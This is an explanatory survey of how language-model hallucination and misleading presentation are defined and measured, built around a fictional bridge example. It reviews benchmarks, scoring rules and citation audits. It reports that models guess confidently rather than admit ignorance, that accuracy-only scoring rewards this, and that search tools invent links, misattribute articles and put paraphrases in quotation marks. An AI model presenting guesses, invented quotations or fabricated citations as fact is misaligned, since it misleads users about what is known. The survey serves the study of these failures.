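# Hallucination and misleading presentation in language model answers

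## What hallucination and misleading presentation mean

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and answers questions by writing likely continuations, a word or part of a word at a time. Hallucination is the usual name for such a model presenting, as fact, content that is false or has no basis. An answer can also mislead through its form, even when its words are true, because readers take quotation marks, links, layout and a confident tone as signs of how far to trust it.

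The bridge, engineer, council and web pages in the example below are fictional. Suppose someone asks a model with web search what has happened to the Elmford Bridge, and the model gives an answer with six claims and eight links.

| | The answer | In Elmford | Behind the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1931. | True | Three links: one page confirms the date, two are irrelevant |
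| 2 | It closed in March 2024. | True | One link, to a page that confirms it |
| 3 | Two of its piers had cracks. | True | One link, to a page that does not mention cracks |
| 4 | Repairs will cost £4 million. | False: the cost is £14 million | One link, to a page that gives £14 million |
| 5 | The engineer said: "Replacing it is cheaper than repairing it." | She made the point in other words | One link, to a page that quotes her: "It would cost more to repair than to replace" |
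| 6 | It will reopen in 2027. | Nobody knows yet | One link, to a page that reports the council's hope that it will |

A *claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check by itself. A *source* is a document that the answer cites or that the model received as input; here the sources are the linked pages. A source *supports* a claim if it states or implies the claim. A claim can be true but unsupported, like claim 3, which its source does not mention. It can also be supported but false, as claim 4 would have been if its source had misprinted the amount as £4 million.

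A *factual error* is a claim that does not match the world, whatever its source contains. Claim 4 is the only clear case. A *citation error* is a citation whose source does not exist, does not match its description or does not support the claim next to it. Two of the three links on claim 1 are citation errors, as are the links on claims 3 and 4. The link on claim 6 is another, since a council's hope that the bridge will reopen does not imply that it will. Whether claim 5 has a citation error depends on how strictly one reads the claim. An answer is *ungrounded* if it has at least one unsupported claim, so claim 3 is enough to make this answer ungrounded, even though the claim is true.

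*Presentation* is everything about an answer, other than its claims, that indicates to a reader how far to trust those claims. A *framing error* is wording, selection or emphasis that leaves a false impression, as when claim 6 presents a hope as a schedule. *Misleading formatting* is the use of a visible convention without the thing it normally indicates. In claim 5, the quotation marks indicate the engineer's own words, but they enclose the model's paraphrase. The row of links after claim 1 is a milder case, because three links look like three confirmations.

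Claim 4 is a hallucination by the definition at the start. Claim 3 is harder to classify. The model may have learned about the cracks from another page during training, in which case the claim had a basis and only the link is wrong, or it may have guessed correctly. Readers can't tell which from the answer, and researchers define hallucination differently enough that they would disagree about claim 3 even if they knew.

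### False about the world, unfaithful to a source

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then adopted it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the input document does not support. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. An addition counts even if it is correct, in which case they call it a "factual hallucination". For example, one of their models summarised an article about the London mayoral race and correctly gave the year as 2016, which the article did not contain. Claim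 3 is a case of the same kind.

Their results show how far hallucination in this sense differs from falsehood. Three trained annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in 73.1% of those written by the best of four models. The rate was 76.9% for the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, presumably because the journalists added background they knew. But over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Unsupported claims were therefore not always false, but lack of support was a fairly good sign of falsehood in summaries by those early models.

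The second sense developed as models began to answer questions without a source document. In this sense, a hallucination is fluent content that is false about the world. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how the two senses differ. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and when someone asks where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. The answer is true but contradicts the source, so it is a hallucination only in the first sense. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a real case of the reverse, in which a claim had a source but was false. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above its search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

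Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, separate hallucination from factual error. They use "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and "factuality" for whether output matches the world. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo", it has made a factual error without hallucinating. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where the document puts them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination, even though the games were in Paris. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this split because the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also defines hallucination by the training data, and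 counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. These definitions are hard to apply because readers cannot search the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to build test questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it.

Liu and colleagues think that all of these are one failure measured against different references. An evaluator first chooses what counts as the truth (a document, a database or the world) and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim *c* in the answer to a prompt *x* then gets a value *T*(*x*, *c*), which is true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. With the linked pages as the reference, claim 4 is correctly labeled false. Claim 3 is unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination, although Maynez and colleagues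 would count it as one. The unified definition therefore excludes some of what it is meant to cover, unless the evaluator adds a rule that the page is a complete account and anything missing from it is false. Still, Liu and colleagues are right to demand that everyone name their reference, because doing so removes much of the disagreement over claim 3.

More detailed classifications mostly keep both senses. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of models for detecting hallucinations, lists eleven types under the headings of faithfulness and factuality. Claim 4 counts as a contradiction with the input. Claim 3 counts as "baseless information" only if the task was to stick to the given text. Claim 5 fits badly because the list has no obvious place for quotation marks around a fair paraphrase. The nearest type, fictional attribution, covers invented quotations that no reliable source can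 confirm or disprove, but the linked page disproves this one. The list covers format and tone only where the output fails to follow the user's instructions about them.

### Truth against presentation

Some recent definitions consider how an answer is presented. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify existing definitions by what makes the output incorrect and by how plausible or confident it has to be. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported having done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues would restrict the word to confident errors, where "confident" means only that the response does not express uncertainty. They reject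 fluency as the test because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reach the same definition in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They describe an error with a suitable hedge as "a hypothesis offered for consideration", but require the hedge to reflect how uncertain the model is about that particular answer. If a model attaches "I may be wrong" to every sentence, readers can't tell which claims are more doubtful. Honest presentation therefore means wording each claim to match how well founded it is, and hedging every claim can fail that test as badly as stating them all with confidence.

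Crossing truth with presentation gives four cells.

| | Honest presentation | Misleading presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **True content** | Claim 2: the bridge closed in March 2024, with a link to a page that confirms it | Claim 3: the piers had cracks, with a link to a page that does not mention them |
| **False content** | "I found no figure for the repairs. My guess, without a source, is about £4 million." | Claim 4: repairs will cost £4 million, stated flatly, with a link to a page that gives £14 million |

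The Elmford answer contains no example for the lower left cell, so the guess shown there is an addition. A plain count of wrong figures would include both that guess and claim 4. Kim and colleagues and Yona and colleagues would call only claim 4 a hallucination, as would anyone using a definition that contains the words "as fact".

Claims 5 and 6 don't fit into a cell of the table. Claim 5 reports the engineer's view correctly but misreports her words, and claim 6 will be neither true nor false until 2027.

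### How a model comes to write a fluent falsehood

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the errors by comparing writing with an easier task. Show a classifier a mixture of valid statements and random plausible errors, half and half, and ask of each one whether it is valid. A model that could write only valid statements could also pass this test, so wherever the test is hard, writing must go wrong too. Their bound is

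err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, err_iiv is the error rate on the is-it-valid test, |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements over the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration which they argue is small after pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text. Birthdays make a good illustration. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern connects a name to a date, so the test is hopeless for any birthday that the training text leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

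Language models can give false answers in the correct form. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that spelling and parentheses follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers. Each gave a plausible computer science title, a university and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

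The same reasoning applies to quotations and references. News stories contain a vast number of sentences in which an official's name introduces a short quotation, and a model can learn that pattern thoroughly. What one engineer told one local paper appears once, if at all, but the model can write a quotation without having stored the original words. Giving the model the source page helps less than one might expect. Maynez and colleagues observe that the usual training of summarisers rewards likely text and does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the document, so a sentence can depart from the source and still score as probable. That would account for a paraphrase in quotation marks, and perhaps for the loss of a digit from £14 million.

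Later training tries to teach models to admit ignorance, but some tests work against this because a guess scores better than "I don't know". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers a question or declines it. A circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names switch it off. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally if a name is familiar but the model has nothing else stored about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.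 Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now.

Models can give wrong answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. Kim and colleagues gave models 30 paraphrases of each test question, under several instructions and sampling settings, and some wrong answers became correct when the question was reworded. They compare these errors to people answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. They use the term "confabulations" for errors that persist under every rewording, though the two kinds of error can look identical to a reader.

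### One failure or two

When claim 4 misleads a reader, its falsehood and its presentation can be seen as a single failure, because the flat wording and the link gave the reader no reason to check the wrong figure. Defining hallucination as confident error assumes this view. Shao separates how a system generates false content from how people receive it, and suggests that fluency and an authoritative tone invite trust, but notes that this persuasiveness still needs testing. On the single-failure view, falsehood and presentation would be the same failure, described in terms of the text in one case and the reader in the other.

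In the other cells, only one of the two failures occurs. Claim 3 is accurate about the bridge but misleads readers about the evidence, while the hedged guess of £4 million is wrong but honestly presented. False content and misleading presentation also need different fixes, since a developer could correct every figure in the Elmford answer and still leave the invented quotation in place. The distinction matters for measurement too, because a score for one failure might be a poor guide to the other.

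## How evaluations measure factual error

Researchers who measure factual error mostly check what an answer claims rather than how it presents those claims. For short answers, a grader usually compares the whole reply with a known correct answer. For long answers, an evaluator usually splits the text into claims and checks each one.

### Grading short answers

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that each have a single indisputable answer. They looked for questions that were hard for GPT-4, so a model's score is a poor guide to how often it errs on everyday questions. A grader, usually another language model, uses the question and the correct answer to mark each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues think an ideal model would answer as many questions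 correctly as possible and not attempt those where it lacks confidence. Researchers have since tested Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA questions.

Hedges make little difference to the grade. Under the instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, the grader should accept "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as a correct answer about Barack Obama's children. A hedged reply that settles on a wrong answer is incorrect, and a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted. If £4 million is the wrong figure for the Elmford repairs, a flat "£4 million" and an openly unsourced guess of "about £4 million" would both be incorrect, although only the flat answer misleads the reader about its basis.

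Language model graders are fairly reliable. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared a language model's grades with carefully checked labels for 240 randomly chosen replies and found 97.1% agreement. A simple program that matched replies against lists of accepted answers agreed with the labels on only 83.8%.

Bang and colleagues describe the usual summary measures, including the share of all questions a model answers correctly, the share it answers correctly among those it attempts, and the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The last two rows of the table below follow from their figures.

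| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Incorrect | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not attempted | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct among those attempted | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| F-score | 23.4% | 20.9% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. The F-score ranks GPT-5-mini higher, but it still rewards a good deal of guessing. If *c* is the share of questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, the F-score equals 2*c*/(1 + *a*), and one more guess raises it whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For GPT-5-mini, that threshold is about 12%, so the model could improve its score with guesses that are wrong seven times out of eight.

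### Splitting long answers into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one grade for the whole would hide most of what matters. The evaluator, typically a language model, therefore splits the text into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense by itself: "It closed in March 2024" becomes "The Elmford Bridge closed in March 2024". The evaluator then looks up each claim and calculates

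factual precision = true claims / all claims

FActScore (2023) applied this procedure to biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference. SAFE (2024) used Google searches to check the claims instead.

In the Elmford answer, claims 1, 2 and 3 are true and claim 4 is false. An evaluator who judges claim 5 by its meaning and accepts the forecast in claim 6 will count five true claims out of six, or 83%. One who requires the engineer's exact words in claim 5 and a firm basis for the date in claim 6 will count three, or 50%. An evaluator could also reasonably drop claim 6 because nobody can check it yet, which gives 80% or 60%, depending on how they judge claim 5. These evaluators agree on every fact about the bridge and differ only over what claims 5 and 6 assert.

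Splitting an answer into claims also discards most of its presentation. Claim 5 becomes "The engineer said that replacing the bridge is cheaper than repairing it", which no longer presents the words as a direct quotation. Splitting also removes the links, so claim 3 gets full credit even though its source does not mention cracks. The evaluator may drop a hedge by rewriting "repairs may cost about £4 million" as a definite statement of cost. Emphasis is lost too, because a claim in the headline counts as much as one in the last line.

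The order of claims can mislead even when every claim is true. The Elmford answer mentions the closure and then the cracks, which suggests that the cracks caused the closure. If the council had closed the bridge for resurfacing and found the cracks afterwards, both claims would still be marked true. Xu and colleagues classify such cases as "factual inference error", a category that covers causes and effects in the wrong order and the omission of key details. Checking claims separately will usually miss both kinds of error. An answer with a single true claim has 100% precision however much it leaves out, and an answer of "I don't know" has no precision score because it contains no claims.

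Some recent evaluators mark false words within the text, which keeps their context visible. Xu and colleagues' models classify an error, mark its position and write a correction. They trained the models on about 90,000 examples, most of which contained errors that GPT-4o had deliberately inserted. On their own test set, their main model correctly judged whether a text contained a hallucination 89.1% of the time. It did much worse at identifying factual errors, with an F-score of about 36% for facts wrongly recalled and 27% for errors of inference. It often labeled text with these errors as free of hallucination, mainly, they think, because it lacked the background knowledge, and a checker that relies on its own memory can lack the same knowledge as the model it checks.

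### A test that counts expressed doubt

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic, and human annotators labeled the replies. It counts a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, but only as an error if the model expresses doubt. SimpleQA's grader would mark both incorrect. The *HalluScore* definition is close to the one that Kim and colleagues and Yona and colleagues recommend.

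Their other rules are less tidy. Any answer that contains a phrase such as "many people believe" counts as a factual hallucination. The rule may be meant to catch models that repeat a myth, but taken literally it also applies to "many people believe that cracking your fingers causes arthritis, but it doesn't". "I don't know" counts as an error, although the annotators label it "no hallucination". If the main answer is right but some of the detail is wrong, they label the reply "no hallucination" and record the false part separately. They would probably label the Elmford answer "no hallucination", since it is right that the bridge has closed, and record the £4 million only as a "partial hallucination".

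GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25.15%, followed by Claude Opus at 33.01%. OpenAI's o3 reached 80.05% and Noon, an Arabic model, 85.01%. These rates are high partly because Alansari and Luqman deliberately chose difficult questions. They tried 1,153 questions on the same 17 models and kept the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more of the kinds the models had struggled with. The results therefore compare models on difficult questions and don't show how often they hallucinate in ordinary use.

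It is also unclear why GPT-5 did better, because Alansari and Luqman give no separate rates for hedged errors and abstentions. GPT-5 may have known more or admitted doubt more often. The study's prompt asked for brief answers without details, which left little room for hedging.

The partial hallucination rates run from 0.00 to 0.04 in a column labeled as percentages. They are presumably proportions, which would mean up to 4% of replies, because a single reply out of 827 is already 0.12%. If so, Claude Opus added false details in about 3% of its replies, which averaged 25 words, and GPT-5 did so in about 1% of its replies, which averaged 8 words. Longer answers have more room for such additions, and the headline rate doesn't count them.

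### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most influential benchmarks don't separate errors from abstentions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from popular leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to score replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But even on WildBench, a "fair" reply with factual errors can earn 5 or 6 points, while a reply that admits ignorance may earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user.

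Kalai and colleagues argue that giving points only for correct answers rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and "I don't know" has an expected score of 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and to decide which models to release, so they end up selecting for guessing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that additional hallucination tests can do much about this while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. Better knowledge will not remove the problem either. Some questions have no available answer, as they point out, and the reopening date of the Elmford Bridge is one example.

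Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question, together with the scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version later published in *Nature*.) If a model is 60% confident that the Elmford repairs will cost £4 million, its guess is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong scoring the same guess is worth +0.6. At *t* = 0.5, where a wrong answer costs 1 point, the guess is worth +0.2 and the model should answer.

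Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea from human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that developers should tell the model the penalty and build it into the benchmarks they already use. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't adjust its caution to match, and no single level of caution is best for every test.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the change would alter developers' incentives. They gave SimpleQA to four frontier models of the time and tried a basic safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows results without and with this check when the question did not mention the scoring rule. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

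| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer trying to rank higher on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. With no penalty, the model was told never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers.

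Counting errors separately from abstentions also changes how models rank. GPT-5's accuracy was 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, but when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 and the question didn't state the scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher because it abstained more. When the question stated the rule and the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored.

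### Objections to the penalty

Stating a threshold does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 short questions. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% on half of the questions at *t* = 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

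Without the extra line, the higher threshold even reduced abstention slightly. Some models declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent unless their confidence changed. In the worst case, 40% of a model's decisions were inconsistent in this way. Moon also showed the models their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so poor self-knowledge alone does not explain the failure. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has weighed the risk of error. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its abstentions respond to the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

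Larger models do better, though not uniformly. The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. In *I-CALM* (2026), which tests stated payoffs on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 barely changed the share of the model's answers that were wrong (42.5% against 41.8%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. But a correct answer still earned only 1 point, so a model maximizing its score would have abstained on every question.

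A model also needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the rule so that, at a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, but cautions that such an incentive does not give the model that estimate. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to train one model to follow any threshold in its prompt and finds that they had difficulty, perhaps because training across the full range of thresholds made it hard to learn a consistent strategy. Developers could instead apply the threshold outside the model, by having it rate its own answers, adjusting those ratings against known results and withholding any answer below the threshold. Moon found that this method worked better than the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.5, but worse than that line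 at *t* = 0.75 when the ratings were adjusted on one set of questions and used on another.

These results are stronger evidence against adding the rule to a prompt as a quick fix than against using it to score answers. A model that ignores the threshold gets a low score, as it should on a test of caution. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so good behaviour under a stated rule might not carry over to real questions. The right threshold also depends on the subject, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

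They also concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are crude categories. The scoring rule, like SimpleQA, has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess £4 million". In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead have the model state a numerical confidence with each answer, and training rewards it both for being correct and for stating its confidence accurately. They measure the accuracy of the confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer "£4 million" is wrong, the penalty is 0.36 when the model stated 60% confidence and 1 when it stated 100%, so the score depends on how the model presents the same error.

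Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, as a measure of hallucination. A model could give only wrong answers, attach 0% confidence to each, and be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues would say it hallucinates 100% of the time. Under Alansari and Luqman's rules, every answer would be an error but none would be a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

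## How evaluations measure citation errors

Claim 3 of the Elmford answer gets full credit on measures of factual error despite its citation error. To catch such errors, researchers use several tests, since a citation can pass one and fail the next. They check whether the source exists, whether the answer describes it correctly, whether the source supports the claim and whether the model used it.

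| Test | Usual method | A citation that passes but fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link, or look for the title in a catalogue | A real court case that the answer attributes to a fictional judge |
| Does the answer describe it correctly? | Compare the headline, author and publisher with the source | A correctly labeled page about the Elmford Bridge that does not mention cracks |
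| Does it support the claim? | Read the source and the claim together | A page that names Berlin as Germany's capital, when the model answered from memory |
| Did the model use it? | Change the sources and see whether the citation moves | (last test) |

All eight Elmford links lead to real pages, and the answer gives no titles or dates that could be wrong, so each of its citation errors is a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The answer alone doesn't show which pages the model used.

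### Invented links

A program can test whether a link works without reading anything. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in reply to 100 research queries. Eight of the systems were models with web search, and two were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. If a link was dead, Rao and colleagues looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and invented if it had none. The table shows five of the ten systems.

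| | Links | Dead | Of which invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Google's research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models with search, at 10.7% of all links against 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average model with search, so the results are better evidence about Google's agent than about agents in general. Four OpenAI models with search had no stale links, which suggests that they were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

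Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate them, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. Websites that block automated visitors are another source of error. In a second test, 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits such visits. Rao and colleagues counted those links as working after spot checks. Counting them as dead would have raised the model's rate of dead links from 8.5% to 26.7%.

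That second test covered 168,021 links that three models gave in answers to expert questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% of the links were dead. GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's links were twice as likely to be dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst in medicine, where 17.4% of its links failed. Models that write references from memory do worse. Rao and colleagues cite two studies of such references. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its scholarly references and GPT-4 18%, and *GhostCite* (2026) found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models.

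Dead links are fairly easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, most of which probably worked. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

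However, the tool does not compare the page with the claim. A model could pass its check by replacing an invented link with a working link to an irrelevant page, and the reader would lose the most obvious warning, a page that doesn't open.

### Real articles, wrong descriptions

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They gave each tool every excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link,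 for 1,600 queries in all. They then checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and link.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 cases. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong answers, because they declined less often.

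Even when Grok 3 identified the right article, it often made up the URL, and 154 of its citations over 200 queries led to error pages. Other tools linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the publisher's own page. That deprives the publisher of credit and visitors, but a faithful copy is just as useful to a reader who wants to check a fact.

The test measures whether the tools can find the source of text the user supplies, not whether a cited source supports a claim. It ran each query only once, although answers to the same query can vary, and some publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges these limits but argues that a tool should report when it can't find an article. It also quotes the BBC's view that audiences trust an answer more when it cites a trusted brand, but testing that would require experiments on readers.

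### Citation recall and precision

The usual measures of support date from an audit of four early AI search engines. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them as

citation recall = claims fully supported by their citations / all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Each sentence counted as one claim. Annotators judged a sentence supported if a typical listener would accept it with "According to the cited pages" in front of it. Every statement about the world needed a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be news to another.

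Recall and precision penalize different faults. A model that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but almost no precision. If it instead gave only one good citation in a long answer, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be low.

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it. In an example from Liu, Zhang and Liang, a sentence on cycling mentions heart health and lower cholesterol, with a separate link for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both links count.

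In the Elmford answer, the linked pages support claims 1 and 2, and they support claim 5 if the evaluator judges the quotation by its meaning. Recall is then 3/6. One of the three links on claim 1 supports it, and the links on claims 2 and 5 support theirs, so precision is 3/8. An evaluator who requires the engineer's exact words will reject claim 5, which lowers recall to 2/6 and precision to 2/8. The page behind claim 6 connects the reopening with 2027, which might count as partial support, but no other link supplies the missing part, so the scores stay the same.

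The same answer had a factual precision of 83% when the evaluator judged the quotation by meaning and accepted the forecast. Its citation recall was only 50%, because claims 3 and 6 lost credit.

Both citation measures ignore how important a claim is. Deleting the two irrelevant links on claim 1 would raise precision from 3/8 to 3/6 and leave the wrong repair bill in place. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe an answer about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. It attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", the only part that the user had asked about. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question.)

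Liu, Zhang and Liang ran 1,450 queries through each of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines with the most accurate citations tended to give the answers that annotators found least helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made citations accurate but added irrelevant material. Four engines are too few to show a general rule, and the products have changed since, but researchers still use both measures.

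### Correctness and groundedness in legal research

Citation recall does not distinguish a claim with a bad citation from a claim with none. Lawyers have reason to care about the difference. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) built it into their test of legal research tools. They first judged whether a response was correct, meaning relevant and free of factual errors, and if it was, they judged its groundedness. For example, a response might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. It is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, and "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which does not support the claim. If it cites nothing, they call it "ungrounded", a narrower use of the word than the one introduced with the Elmford answer.

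Magesh and colleagues count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call a correct response without citations "incomplete", because it makes no false statement about a source. If the Elmford answer had contained only claim 3, it would be a hallucination with its link and incomplete without it. Citation recall would be zero in both cases. They consider a real but irrelevant source potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because readers have to open and understand it to notice the error.

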